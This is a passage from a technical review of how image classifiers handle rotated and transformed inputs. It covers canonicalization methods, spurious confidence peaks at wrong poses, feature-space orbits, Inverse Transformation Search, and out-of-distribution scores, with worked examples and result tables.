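Training rewards the canonicalizer for assigning a high probability to "no rotation" on every training image. It can't do this for every possible image because, by design, rotating an image shifts the whole score curve by the same angle.

With mixed poses, these demands conflict. Consider a made-up set of nearly identical moths, of which a share $q$ is turned by 90 degrees. If the canonicalizer estimates a rotation of zero for the upright moths, it has to estimate 90 degrees for the turned ones, but training demands zero for both. The penalty for each image is minus the logarithm of the probability of "no rotation". For an upright moth, the average penalty is lowest when

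$$p(\text{no rotation})=1-q,\qquad p(\text{quarter turn})=q$$

With $q=0.3$, the score has a second minimum at a quarter turn, only 0.85 higher than the first. Mixed poses create this false minimum, although one would expect them to flatten the score curve of an ordinary classifier. In practice, the canonicalizer can also memorise unusual images if there are only a few. If there are many, it may not learn any consistent pose, according to Schmidt and Stober.

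Their remedy corrects the training images while the networks train:

1. Train the canonicalizer and the classifier together for $N$ epochs.
2. Estimate the rotation of every training image and compute its loss.
3. Take the fraction $\alpha$ of images with the highest loss and undo their estimated rotations.
4. Continue training on the corrected images, and repeat.

The program stores the combined rotation of each image and applies it to the original, so repeated corrections don't accumulate blur. The best settings overall were $N=5$ and $\alpha=1$ percent. On NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, the procedure rotated only 1.2 percent of the images when training one type of network. At the best settings, twenty rounds in 100 epochs could have rotated up to 20 percent of the images, so the procedure probably selected many of the same images repeatedly. A high loss doesn't prove that a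 bird is tilted, since images of rare or unclear birds can also have a high loss.

Schmidt and Stober also prove that the poses converge under certain conditions. Let $\sigma_t^2$ be the variance of the poses after $t$ rounds, and let $\beta$ be the variance of the re-aligned images as a fraction of the variance of the whole dataset. Then approximately

$$\sigma_t^2=\big[1-\alpha(1-\beta)\big]^t\,\sigma_0^2$$

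With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.5$, each round multiplies the variance by 0.995. Twenty rounds reduce it by about 10 percent, and halving it takes 138 rounds. The variance may fall faster in practice, because the formula assumes that the images left alone are as spread out as the whole dataset, while the procedure aims to select the most misaligned images for change.

The result requires $\beta$ to be less than 1 in every round, which already assumes that the corrections work. It also assumes that the poses cluster around one main pose and that errors in either direction cancel out. A false minimum at a quarter turn can break these conditions, because the procedure may then turn images of upright birds on their sides and train on them. Schmidt and Stober acknowledge that a consistent error can shift the whole dataset towards a tilted pose, and that the method may fail on datasets with several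 common poses.

The paper reports the gains only in plots, without exact numbers. On rotated NABirds photographs, re-alignment clearly improved the canonicalizer, and the system matched a classifier trained on rotated images. On ordinary photographs, its accuracy was equal to that of the standard classifier or slightly lower. The other test used EU-Moths, a set of 1,650 moth photographs in 200 classes, with 17 rotations and three sizes. There the method beat every alternative except the classifier trained on images with the same transformations. The abstract claims results on four datasets, but the experiments cover only these two.

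Accuracy on the moths was not highest for the untransformed photographs. Schmidt and Stober take this as a sign that the average pose of the training images had drifted. The test couldn't have revealed a narrow peak at a quarter turn, because its 17 evenly spaced rotations were about 21 degrees apart and none except zero was a multiple of 90 degrees.

Re-alignment makes the training poses more uniform, so if alignment causes the peaks, the classifier's own score curve should have stronger peaks afterwards. Schmidt and Stober measured the combined system's accuracy, not this curve. Re-alignment corrected so few images that any difference might have been too small to see.

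### Training the network together with the choice of pose

Lin and Levie (2025), in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, let the classifier choose the pose during training as well as testing. Each class has its own output between 0 and 1 and its own search. If $\Psi_j$ is the output for class $j$ and $R_\theta$ a rotation by $\theta$, the score of the class is

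$$F_j(x)=\max_\theta\Psi_j(R_\theta x)$$

and the answer is the class with the highest score. Lin and Levie compare this to a person who turns a sheet of paper to see whether any orientation looks like a horse, then does the same for a dog and a cat.

Whether training removes a peak depends on its class. The usual loss for separate outputs is

$$L=-\log F_y(x)-\sum_{j\neq y}\log\big(1-F_j(x)\big)$$

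where $y$ is the correct class. Suppose an upright picture of a horse scores 0.9 for "horse" and 0.1 for "dog", but the dog output rises to 0.95 when the picture lies on its side. Ordinary training on the upright picture gives a loss of 0.21 and ignores this peak. With adaptive canonicalization the loss is 3.10, almost all of it due to the peak, so training pushes the peak down. But if the horse output were the one to reach 0.95 at 90 degrees, the loss would fall to 0.16 and training would reinforce the peak.

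The method thus discourages peaks for wrong classes on the training images but allows peaks for the correct class in any pose. Lin and Levie see this freedom as an advantage. For example, the network can detect a horse's head only diagonally above its legs and rely on the search to rotate the horse to match. A peak for the correct class doesn't harm the classification, but it need not occur in the upright pose. New images can still have peaks for wrong classes, and the method can't distinguish a 6 from a 9 that differs only by a half turn, because the search finds the same poses for both.

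Lin and Levie also prove that the scores change continuously with the image. If a small change in a picture alters the horse output by at most 0.01 at every angle, the maximum over all angles also changes by at most 0.01, even if the angle that produces it jumps from 0 to 90 degrees. With an ordinary canonicalizer, such a jump gives the classifier a very different picture and can abruptly change its answer. They report that their method gave better results on molecules, proteins and three-dimensional point clouds than data augmentation, ordinary canonicalization or networks with built-in symmetry. How the method affects peaks on rotated photographs remains open.

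### Why augmentation can leave peaks in place

Data augmentation, which means training on randomly transformed copies of the images, is the most direct way to change the poses in the training data. It doesn't always improve accuracy. In one comparison in *Tilt your Head*, accuracy on SI-Size, the set of synthetic pictures with objects of different sizes, was 54.9 percent without augmentation and 45.3 percent with it. For rotation, Tuggener and colleagues found that augmentation made the average accuracy curve nearly flat, but Engstrom and colleagues still found isolated poses at which networks trained with augmentation failed.

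A narrow peak can survive training because it adds little to the loss. Suppose a network gives the correct class of a picture only 1 percent probability across a 2-degree range of rotation. The loss there is 4.6, but the range covers only 1/180 of a full circle, so it adds about 0.026 to the picture's average loss. If training shows the picture at 90 random angles, there is a 61 percent chance that none of them falls within the range. Training on other pictures may still correct the error, but this is not guaranteed.

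A flat average can also hide broad peaks. If one picture's confidence is $0.7+0.2\cos2\theta$ and another's is $0.7-0.2\cos2\theta$, the average is 0.7 at every angle. Yet each curve ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, and the second is highest at 90 degrees.

Such peaks are likely in rare classes. *Learning to Transform for Generalizable Instance-wise Invariance* (Singhal, 2023) cites earlier work in which the invariance that networks learnt on common classes failed to carry over to rare ones. A confidence curve averaged over all test images gives rare classes little weight, so it could look flat even if their curves still rise and fall. Plotting the gap between each image's highest and lowest confidence, class by class, would show whether augmentation had flattened the individual curves or only their average.

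## Measurements inside the encoder

A score curve records a network's output at each angle, but not how the network processes the image to produce that output. Inside the network, the encoder maps each rotated version $R_\theta x$ of an image $x$ to a feature vector $h(R_\theta x)$. As the image turns, this vector moves through feature space. A 360-degree rotation restores the original image, so the vector's orbit is a closed path.

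The last layer assigns an energy to every point in feature space:

$$-E(h)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{w_k\cdot h+b_k}$$

Because the weights and biases are fixed, minus the energy is a fixed function of the features. The score curve shows the value of this function along the path through feature space. A confidence curve shows the value of a different function along the same path.

### Regular and uneven paths

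An encoder is invariant to rotation if it gives every rotated version of an image the same features. The path is then a single point and the score curve is flat. This rules out spurious peaks, but it also means that a search for the canonical pose can't distinguish one rotation from another.

An equivariant encoder changes the features by a rule that depends only on the angle:

$$h(R_\theta x)=\rho(\theta)\,h(x)$$

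where $\rho(\theta)$ is a matrix. If these matrices are themselves rotations, the path is regular: the feature vector keeps its length, and equal turns of the image move it by equal distances. Raw pixels come close to this, because an ideal rotation only moves brightness around. *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* (2014) describes a model with such a path built in. One vector represents the object, a three-dimensional rotation acting on it represents each pose, and a neural network turns the result into an image.

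An ordinary encoder follows no such rule. Its feature vector may hardly move over some ranges of angles and move far over others, and the vector's length may also change.

A regular path doesn't guarantee a flat score curve. The two-detector example from the theory section can be rebuilt with the features $\cos2\theta$ and $\sin2\theta$ and biases of 3 and 2:

$$f_A=3+3\cos2\theta=6\cos^2\theta,\qquad f_B=2-2\cos2\theta=4\sin^2\theta$$

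The feature vector now moves around a perfect circle at constant speed, but the logits are unchanged at every angle, so the confident error at 90 degrees remains. Conversely, a very uneven path can produce a flat score curve if all its movement lies in the null space of the last layer.

Energy can dip only where the path of the features bends or turns back, because minus the energy is a convex function of the features and so cannot peak along a straight line. In the original two-detector example, the features move in a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and reverse at 90 degrees, where the energy dips. With two classes, confidence also cannot peak on a straight stretch, but with three or more it can.

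### The claim that networks distort orbits

Schmidt and Stober write that ordinary networks "corrupt the geometry of group orbits" and that the energy therefore fluctuates along the orbit. They support both claims with citations rather than measurements. For the fluctuation, they cite a 2018 work on visualising loss landscapes, which researchers usually plot over a network's weights rather than over versions of an image.

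For the distortion they cite Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, who studied variational autoencoders. These models compress an image into a short list of numbers, its latent vector, and use a second network, the generator, to turn that vector back into an image. Equal steps in latent space can change the image by very unequal amounts. If $J$ is the matrix of the generator's rates of change, a path $z_t$ through latent space produces a path through image space of length

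$$\int\lVert J(z_t)\,\dot z_t\rVert\,dt$$

Arvanitidis and colleagues automatically grouped handwritten digits by their latent vectors, and the groups were more accurate when the distances between vectors accounted for the generator's distortion. On three sets of digits, straight-line distances gave F-scores (a measure of how well the groups match the true digits) of 78, 78 and 65 percent, while the adjusted distances gave 94, 90 and 81 percent.

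The citation is reasonable insofar as the formula applies to any smooth network, including a classifier's encoder, and ordinary training doesn't force the encoder to preserve distances. But a generator maps latent vectors to images, while a classifier's encoder works in the opposite direction and has a different training objective, so the size of the distortion in a generator is not evidence about its size in an encoder. Distorted distances also don't imply a fluctuating energy, as the circle example shows.

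Another finding by Arvanitidis and colleagues is more relevant to spurious peaks. Their models also estimate how uncertain each generated image is, and away from the training data these estimates were sometimes high and sometimes low, regardless of the actual error. A classifier's energy behaves similarly on poses that its training never covered. To improve the uncertainty estimates, Arvanitidis and colleagues used a radial basis function network that becomes more uncertain with distance from the data. Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence of similar networks falls far from the training data.

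Strong distortion isn't universal even among generative models. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) reports "surprisingly little curvature" in variational autoencoders trained on photographs of faces and house numbers. Straight lines in latent space were close to the shortest paths between images. These results cover one type of model and two collections of real images, and the paper warns that others may differ.

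### Uneven paths in image classifiers

*Geodesics of learned representations* (Hénaff and Simoncelli, 2015) provides more direct evidence from the classifier VGG-16. Hénaff and Simoncelli took two versions of a picture that differed by a 4-degree rotation, an 8-pixel shift or a 10 percent change in size. They then computed a sequence of intermediate pictures whose features formed the shortest possible path between the two. If an encoder maps a small rotation to a straight line, this sequence should show the picture gradually rotating.

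With features from the network's third pooling layer, the sequences failed for all three transformations. The middle picture looked like a double exposure of the first and last rather than a picture rotated halfway. Features that followed a regular circular path, turning at the same rate as the image, would have passed this test, because a 4-degree arc strays from a straight line by less than 1 percent of the distance between its ends.

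Hénaff and Simoncelli suspected aliasing in the max-pooling layers, so they replaced them with a smoother operation that squares the responses, blurs them over a window 6 pixels wide and takes the square root. The sequences then followed the true transformations closely. Some of the unevenness over small rotations therefore has the same cause as the jumps after one-pixel shifts. Depth also helped, since with the smoother pooling the third layer handled shifts better than the first and second, even when all three drew on equally large areas of the picture.

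The comparison is mostly visual and covers only 4 degrees of rotation. It concerns a middle layer, so later layers could still straighten the path or bend it further.

Henderson and Serences measured Fisher information over the full range of edge directions. This is roughly the squared speed at which the features change as the direction changes, with each feature weighted by its reliability. Its peaks mean that the features change at an uneven rate, and because the peaks moved with the training data, the unevenness comes partly from the poses in training. Henderson and Serences didn't rotate a single picture through all the directions, so this is an average tendency and not the path of any one image.

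Together, these two studies make it likely that ordinary classifiers distort orbits. Neither measured energy or confidence along the path, so it is still an inference that the distortion leads to spurious peaks.

### Reading the angle from the features

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) examined four large pretrained encoders. CLIP and SigLIP were trained to match pictures with captions, DINOv2 was trained on pictures alone, and the fourth is the encoder from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The test pictures included printed and handwritten English letters, as well as characters from Omniglot, a collection of 50 handwritten scripts.

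The first measurement was the cosine similarity between the features of each upright character and those of its rotated version, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Similarity generally fell as the angle grew, most steeply for DINOv2. The decline was fairly steady for English letters, but for Omniglot scripts the similarity sometimes rose again at a larger angle, which could raise the score of the correct class. Some of these rises may occur because certain characters resemble themselves after a rotation. The encoders also had no classifier attached, so there was no confidence score to confirm a peak.

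Qiu and colleagues then trained linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from an encoder's features while the encoder itself stays unchanged. Here it received the features of the upright and rotated pictures together and chose between nine angles from 10 to 90 degrees. The score for angle $a$ was

$$u_a\cdot h(x)+v_a\cdot h(R_\theta x)+c_a$$

with weights $u_a$ and $v_a$ and a constant $c_a$ learnt for each angle. The table shows the probes' accuracy on scripts that they had not seen in training. Guessing would give 11.1 percent.

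| Encoder | 10° | 40° | 50° | 90° | All nine angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 86.5% | 57.3% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 78.3% |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 69.8% | 68.1% | 99.1% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 94.3% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 99.8% | 83.3% |
| DINOv2 | 98.0% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 99.7% | 93.3% |

None of these encoders is invariant to rotation, since a probe can't recover an angle from features that stay the same. Success on unseen scripts also implies that the features of different characters change in partly similar ways as the characters rotate, though the probes don't measure how regular these changes are.

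The low accuracy at 40 and 50 degrees fits Henderson and Serences's finding that features change fastest near the horizontal and vertical. But a simpler explanation is that the range stops at 90 degrees, so the middle angles have similar alternatives on both sides and are harder to identify.

Being at the end of the range can't be the whole reason 90 degrees was so easy to recognise, because the 10-degree rotation is also at the end and the probes recognised it less reliably. A quarter turn is the only one of the nine rotations that needs no interpolation, so a probe might have recognised it partly by its sharp strokes. Empty corners are unlikely to have been a clue, because the white filling matched the background.

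A probe that recognises a quarter turn 99.1 percent of the time does not measure how confident a classifier would be at that angle. Suppose an encoder has three features: $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$ and a third that depends only on the object. A probe can compute the angle exactly from the first two, but if the classifier's weights use only the third, its score stays the same at every angle. When a probe can decode the angle, a classifier's score could vary with rotation, but whether it does depends on the weights of the last layer.

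Little of this information may reach the output of the language models attached to these encoders. Qiu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B two Omniglot characters and asked whether rotating the first could give the second. It was right 50.7 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. Idefics2, which uses SigLIP as its encoder, reached 53.6 percent on the scripts they tested. The features contained the information and the models made almost no use of it, although the comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because the probes were trained for their task and saw only true pairs.

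### What later layers and pooling discard

Searching for the canonical pose is harder than what these probes do, because there is no upright picture for comparison. Lindner and colleagues tested whether the later layers of a classifier keep enough information for this search. They trained networks to predict whether the classifier would answer correctly, some from the original image and others from the classifier's features or logits, then used the prediction as the search score.

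On EMNIST, the search was less accurate when its input came from a deeper layer. Lindner and colleagues take this as a sign that later layers lose information. This agrees with a 2009 result by Goodfellow and colleagues, cited by Schmidt and Stober, that networks become more invariant with depth. Training for classification would also be expected to have this effect, because it rewards the encoder for separating an A from a B but not for recording how far either is tilted.

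Results on other data complicate this account. On TU Berlin, a set of sketches, late features did about as well as a copy of the classifier retrained for the new task. On ModelNet10, a set of three-dimensional objects recorded as points, a scoring network trained from scratch on the original data did poorly, while a retrained copy of the classifier did well. Both received the same input, so missing information can't explain the difference. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so it can lose information about the pose but not add any, though it can make the remaining information easier to use. Search accuracy reflects both effects. The scoring networks also differed in design between layers, which makes the comparison less exact.

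Much of the loss may occur when a network averages its features over all positions in the image. For example, a feature that detects wheels responds strongly near the bottom of an upright picture of a car and near the top of an upside-down one. If the feature recognises wheels equally well in both pictures, its average is the same, so the average doesn't show which way up the car is. ResNet-50 takes this average just before it computes the logits, so its energy and confidence depend on the layout only as far as individual features encode it.

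Lindner and colleagues measured the effect on SI-Rotation, in which the objects are rotated, a companion to SI-Location and SI-Size. They used ResNet-50 and a score based on the distance to stored training features. Accuracy after the search was 57.8 percent when they averaged the features over the whole picture, and 60.7 percent when they averaged within each cell of a 3-by-3 grid, which keeps a rough layout. The difference is much larger than the reported margins of error, but layout may not be the only cause, because the grid version had 4,096 numbers per picture and the other had 2,048. A fair test would compare vectors of equal size.

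### The length of the feature vector

None of these studies links the length of the feature vector to a peak at a particular angle. Cosine similarity ignores length. The probes received complete feature vectors, but their accuracy doesn't show whether they used the length or only the direction. The closest evidence is indirect. In Lindner and colleagues' search without limits, the energy score lost more accuracy than a cosine-distance score, but the two scores differ in more than their dependence on length.

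The score curve also can't show whether the length of the feature vector varies with the angle. In the two-detector example, the length varies in the original version and stays constant in the circular one, but both versions have the same energy and confidence curves.

It would be easy to record, at each angle, the length of the feature vector $h$ and its cosine with the weights $w_k$ of every class. The product $w_k\cdot h$ is proportional to both, so their contributions can be separated. If the product rises from 2 at 60 degrees to 3 at 90 degrees while the vector becomes 20 percent longer, the cosine must have risen by 25 percent, since $1.2\times1.25=1.5$. As with the score curves, both images would need the same amount of blur.

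## Tests of methods that use the shape of the score curve

Confidence values for several slightly different versions of a picture indicate how the classifier responds to small changes, which a single value does not. A system can use these values to reject an unstable answer or to choose the pose whose score stands out most from its neighbours.

### Agreement between altered copies

*Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2018) used several scores per image to detect errors. In one example, a classifier was equally confident about two photographs but right about only one. Altering the photographs slightly barely changed its probabilities for the correctly classified one but changed them a lot for the other.

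They used five alterations: mirroring the picture left to right, blurring it horizontally, converting it to greyscale, raising its contrast by 30 percent, and slightly brightening its mid-tones. Their detector works as follows:

1. The classifier computes logits for the original picture and the five altered copies.
2. The program sorts the classes by their logits for the original and uses the same order for every copy.
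3. It keeps only the leading classes, five for STL-10 (a set of photographs in ten classes), ten for CIFAR-100 and twenty for ImageNet.
4. A small network with two hidden layers of 70 units receives all these logits, 30 numbers in the case of STL-10, and estimates the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong.

Sorting hides the names of the classes, so the detector can learn that a wrong answer is likely when the second-ranked class overtakes the first in a blurred copy, but not that the classifier often confuses cats with dogs. Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained the detector on pictures outside the classifier's training set, because a classifier makes too few mistakes on the pictures it was trained on.

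They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the test with unknown classes, the classifier was trained without two of the ten classes in STL-10, and the figures are averages over ten choices of those two.

| Error score | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10, two unknown classes |
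|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.715 |
| Detector, original picture only | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.716 |
| Detector, with altered copies | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.762 |

The altered copies helped in all three tests, most with unknown classes, where the detector without them was no better than softmax confidence. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where the AUROC rose from 0.866 to 0.875.

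Disagreement between copies was a poor signal by itself. Bahat and Shakhnarovich also tried a plain threshold on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the class probabilities $p_c$ move when an alteration $t$ changes the picture:

$$D=\sum_c p_c(x)\log\frac{p_c(x)}{p_c(t(x))}$$

This method reached an AUROC of 0.809 with mirrored copies of STL-10 pictures, practically the same as softmax confidence, and only 0.708 with greyscale copies. The gain came from a trained detector that combined the copies with the original logits.

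None of the five alterations rotates the picture, so these results don't show how well the detector would catch errors on rotated objects. In another test, half the pictures were house numbers, which belong to none of the classes in STL-10. A detector trained only on STL-10 reached 0.825, compared with 0.818 for softmax confidence. It reached 0.898 after further training with CIFAR-100 pictures as examples of foreign images, so a detector for rotated pictures would probably need rotated pictures in its training data too.

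Comparing a classifier's answers on slightly rotated copies of an image can't detect an error that persists across those rotations. Sensoy and colleagues' LeNet classified a rotated 1 as a 2 at every angle from 60 to 100 degrees. At 80 degrees, copies turned slightly in either direction would also be classified as a 2. Only a much larger turn would produce a different answer, and the detector would then have to learn which of the two answers to rely on.

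The scoring networks that Lindner and colleagues trained in 2026 also predict whether the classifier is right, but they score each version of a picture separately.

### Counting wins along a search

Schmidt and Stober used agreement more simply in their pose search, Inverse Transformation Search (ITS). The search classifies many versions of a picture, and they counted how often each class came first. This count, which they call class support, brought only a small measured benefit.

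The count favours the class that scores highest at the most poses, and a wrong class can do so at many. In Gal and Ghahramani's series of rotated images of a 1, the correct class would tie with 7 at five images each. Unlike the energy, the count does not reflect how strongly the network responds, so a narrow but pronounced peak at the upright pose would add little to the count.

### How Inverse Transformation Search chooses a pose

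ITS is a form of canonicalization that leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. It handles rotation, scaling and shearing one after another. For each of them, the search does the following:

1. It produces versions of the picture at evenly spaced settings, 17 by default.
2. It runs the classifier on every version several times with dropout and averages the energies.
3. It smooths these averages along the curve, so that each value also reflects its neighbours.
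4. It pads the two ends of the curve with extra values and computes the second difference at each setting, which measures how sharply the curve bends there.
5. It keeps several of the best settings, provided that the classifier gives each a different label, and continues with the next transformation from each of them.

If $u_i$ is the smoothed value at setting $i$, the score of that setting is minus the second difference:

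$$c_i=-(u_{i+1}-2u_i+u_{i-1})=2u_i-u_{i-1}-u_{i+1}$$

This is twice the amount by which $u_i$ exceeds the average of its two neighbours, so a peak has to stand out locally but needn't be the highest point of the curve. Suppose the values are 1, 2, 3.8, 4 and 5 as a picture grows. The highest value is at the largest size. With the end values repeated as padding, the curvature score is 1.6 at the middle size and 1.0 at the largest, so the search selects the slight bump in the middle. This is sensible if scores drift upwards towards extreme sizes, as they did on Fashion-MNIST.

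Taken literally, the formula has the wrong sign. Schmidt and Stober define energy so that low values mean familiarity, so a familiar pose is at a minimum of the energy curve. The second difference is positive at a minimum, so minus the second difference is negative there. With energies of −3.5, −6.0 and −3.5, the middle pose is the most familiar, but its score is −5.0. The formula gives familiar poses high scores only if $u$ is the log-sum-exp of the logits, which is minus the energy. The most likely explanation is a slip in notation, since a program that looked for the least familiar poses would be unlikely to have produced the gains in accuracy that they report.

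### What the padding does to a false peak

The next example is made up and uses only five angles. The second column gives the negative of the energy, so high values indicate familiarity. It has false peaks at both quarter turns. The other columns give the curvature score under different assumptions.

| Angle | Minus energy | Ends repeated | Full circle | Smoothed, ends repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
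| −90° | 6.2 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 0.7 |
| −45° | 3.5 | −5.2 | −5.2 | −0.7 |
| 0° | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| 45° | 3.5 | −5.2 | −5.2 | −0.7 |
| 90° | 6.2 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 0.7 |

The plain maximum is at one of the quarter turns. If the program pads the curve by repeating its end values, the curvature score is highest at the upright pose, with 5.0 against 2.7 for the quarter turns. But on a full circle, the angles beyond 90 degrees have their own values. If these are also 3.5, each false peak has a curvature score of 5.4, and the search again returns a sideways picture.

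In this example, the search selects the upright pose because of the padding, and curvature alone would not have selected it. The padding repeats the end value, so a peak at the end stands above only one neighbour, which halves its score from 5.4 to 2.7. The false peaks could rise to 8.5 before the search preferred them to the upright pose.

The same padding does harm when the correct pose lies at the end of the range. Suppose the picture arrives already turned by 90 degrees. A rotation of −90 degrees would straighten it and has a value of 6.0, while the false peak of 6.2 lies at 0 degrees, where the search leaves the picture unchanged. If all the other values are 3.5, the false peak scores 5.4 and the upright pose only 2.5. The padding therefore favors small corrections. This protects pictures that arrive nearly upright but harms those that most need turning, and the same garment can end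 up in different poses depending on its starting orientation.

Small changes in the picture can also change which pose ITS selects. Lin and Levie point out that ITS is not guaranteed to be continuous. On the full circle, raising the value of the upright pose from 6.0 to just over 6.2 would rotate the selected picture by a quarter turn.

### The effect of smoothing

A second difference responds strongly to narrow peaks. In the sequence 3, 5, 3, the middle value scores 4. In the sequence 3, 6, 6, 6, 3, the outer sixes each score 3 and the middle one scores 0. A narrow spike can therefore beat a higher, broader peak, although Lindner and colleagues found a broad region of good scores preferable for a search with few evaluations. Jumps like those Azulay and Weiss measured after a one-pixel shift would produce many such spikes.

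Smoothing suppresses the spikes, but it can also undo the benefit of the curvature score. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, smoothing followed by the second difference amounts to a single formula for any setting away from the ends. In terms of the unsmoothed values $v$, it is

$$c_i=\tfrac12 v_i-\tfrac14 v_{i-2}-\tfrac14 v_{i+2}$$

The score now compares each pose with those two steps away and ignores its immediate neighbours. In the example with five angles, the upright pose is therefore compared with the two false peaks, and it loses even with repeated end values (last column of the table). With 17 angles, the same weights would cover a much shorter stretch of the curve, so they would do less harm. How much smoothing helps depends on the widths of the true and false peaks, which vary between datasets and are unknown for a new picture.

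### Noise and the number of dropout passes

Averaging over dropout passes deals with a different problem. The energy from each pass contains random error, and the second difference amplifies that error. If the errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of the unsmoothed curvature score after $n$ passes has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{6}{n}}$$

Schmidt and Stober compared 1, 10 and 50 passes. The formula gives $2.4\sigma$, $0.77\sigma$ and $0.35\sigma$ for these numbers.

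Their effect on the choice of pose depends on how far apart the candidates' scores are. In the example with repeated end values, the upright pose leads by 2.3. If the errors are normally distributed with $\sigma=1$, they would lift the right-hand end above the upright pose in about 17 percent of searches with one pass and about 0.2 percent with ten. Going from ten passes to fifty takes five times as much computation and leaves almost no such mistakes.

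Averaging over more dropout passes can't remove a false peak that appears in nearly every pass. It only makes the estimate of the curve more precise, so if the true average curve has its best score at 90 degrees, the search will choose that angle more reliably. Dropout could still help if the classifier's logits for sideways garments depend on a few units that many passes switch off. Comparing the average energy curve with the curve computed without dropout would show whether this happens.

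### Keeping several candidates

Requiring candidates to have different labels prevents the search from filling up with neighbouring angles that lead to the same answer. It also means the correct answer can still be chosen when a wrong one ranks first, as "lakeside" did for the picture of the pizza.

The number of candidates the search keeps limits this protection. If the search keeps only two and false peaks for two different wrong classes outrank the correct pose, it loses the correct answer at the first step. If a false peak has the correct label, the search may keep the wrong pose and discard the right one. This does no harm if the search covers only rotation, but otherwise the search over the next transformation starts from a worse pose.

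The order of the transformations causes a similar problem. While the search compares rotations, the picture is still sheared and the wrong size, so the best angle at that stage may not be the right one once shear and size are corrected. Lindner and colleagues describe ITS as very sensitive to this order. Schmidt and Stober had suggested simulated annealing, which can vary all the transformations together, but they didn't test it.

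*Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) considers energies based on classifier confidence, as ITS does, but it samples transformations at random according to their energy. The system can then average its predictions over several samples, which avoids committing to one pose too early, but the samples still concentrate around a false peak. If sampling followed $e^{-E}$ over the five angles in the example, 68 percent of the samples would come from the two quarter turns and 28 percent from the upright pose. If the classifier gave both sideways pictures the same wrong label, the averaged prediction would probably be that label too.

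### Accuracy with and without the search

Schmidt and Stober's search raised accuracy on transformed test pictures from three datasets, including GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs.

| Dataset | Classifier alone | With ITS | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50.2% | 88.9% | 78% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 25.9% | 38.5% | 17% |
| GTSRB | 32.0% | 66.4% | 51% |

The gains on digits and traffic signs are considerable, given that the classifiers had no additional training. The MNIST figures again exclude the digit 9.

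The gain is smallest on Fashion-MNIST, the dataset whose confidence curve rises at 90 degrees. A larger gain might be expected if curvature and padding dealt well with such false peaks, so some may have survived the search. The table can't establish this, because shrinking and shearing also remove details that distinguish garments, and a search can't restore them. Sorting the remaining errors by the pose that the search selected could separate these causes. Many errors on sideways garments would suggest false peaks, while errors on upright ones would suggest a problem with the classifier or lost detail.

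Results on photographs were mixed. The search lowered accuracy on SI-Location, where it could zoom in on the wrong part of the scene. On SI-Rotation, ITS raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 38.8 to 49.0 percent, according to figures listed by Lindner and colleagues. In their later comparison, averaging the predictions over 16 rotations reached 49.5 percent without choosing a pose. Most of the gain on that test is therefore available without using the curve's shape.

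### Which steps the experiments separate

The accuracy figures compare the complete search with the classifier alone, so they include the benefit of looking at many versions of a picture. Any search would have that benefit, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the curvature score. Schmidt and Stober examined two parts of the search separately, the number of dropout passes and class support.

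Their comparison of score curves doesn't separate the effects of smoothing, the second difference and padding, because the more stable curvature score differed from plain energy in all three. Lindner and colleagues left dropout and smoothing out of their later comparison of scores because many of their models don't use dropout, so that comparison doesn't separate these effects either.

A search over rotation alone would be enough to measure the effect of each step separately. With the same classifier and angles, one could choose the pose by plain energy, smoothed energy, and curvature in turn, first on a half circle with padding and then on a full circle, which needs no padding. The test images should start at every angle, because nearly upright images would make the padding look better than it is.

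### The cost in computation

Handling one transformation at a time keeps the number of versions manageable. Trying every combination of 17 rotations, 17 sizes and 17 degrees of shear would require 4,913 versions of each picture. If ITS keeps two candidates, it uses 17 versions in the first step and 34 in each of the next two, for a total of 85.

If dropout is used with ten passes per version, the 85 versions need 850 passes through the network, compared with one for ordinary classification. The overhead is smaller if only the last layers use dropout, because the earlier layers then process each version only once. A graphics processor can handle the versions within a step in parallel, but the second transformation has to wait for the results of the first.

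Lindner and colleagues timed a form of ITS without dropout on a desktop graphics card. With 60 evaluations per digit, a batch of 128 MNIST digits took 0.14 seconds, or about 1.1 milliseconds per digit. Random search with the same number of evaluations took 0.11 seconds. The delay matters more with slower classifiers. A batch of only 16 three-dimensional objects took 0.61 seconds.

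## Tests of methods that replace the score or limit its use

ITS uses the energy curve differently but still relies on the energy. Another remedy is to replace the energy with a score that doesn't dip at the wrong pose. Lindner and colleagues propose that any OOD score can guide the search for the canonical pose. They reason that training images are common at this pose, so an OOD score should rise as the image moves away from it. They also point out a gap in this argument, which is that a low score indicates a typical pose, but such a pose can still be wrong.

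### Four families of scores

The comparison covered about twenty scores, none of which needs an additional trained network. The first family uses the logits and includes the softmax confidence, the largest logit, the energy and Laplace scores. Laplace scores average over many plausible sets of last-layer weights, much as Kristiadi and colleagues did. ViM adds a penalty to the energy if the feature vector points in directions that training features rarely take.

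A second family of methods changes the network's activations or weights before computing a logit score, on the assumption that unfamiliar images activate the network in unusual patterns. For example, ReAct caps very large activations, and DICE sets to zero the last-layer weights that normally contribute little.

The other two families compare the image's features with those of training images. Prototype scores measure the distance to the average feature vector of a class. Nearest-neighbour scores store the features of many individual training images and average the distances to the $k$ closest ones:

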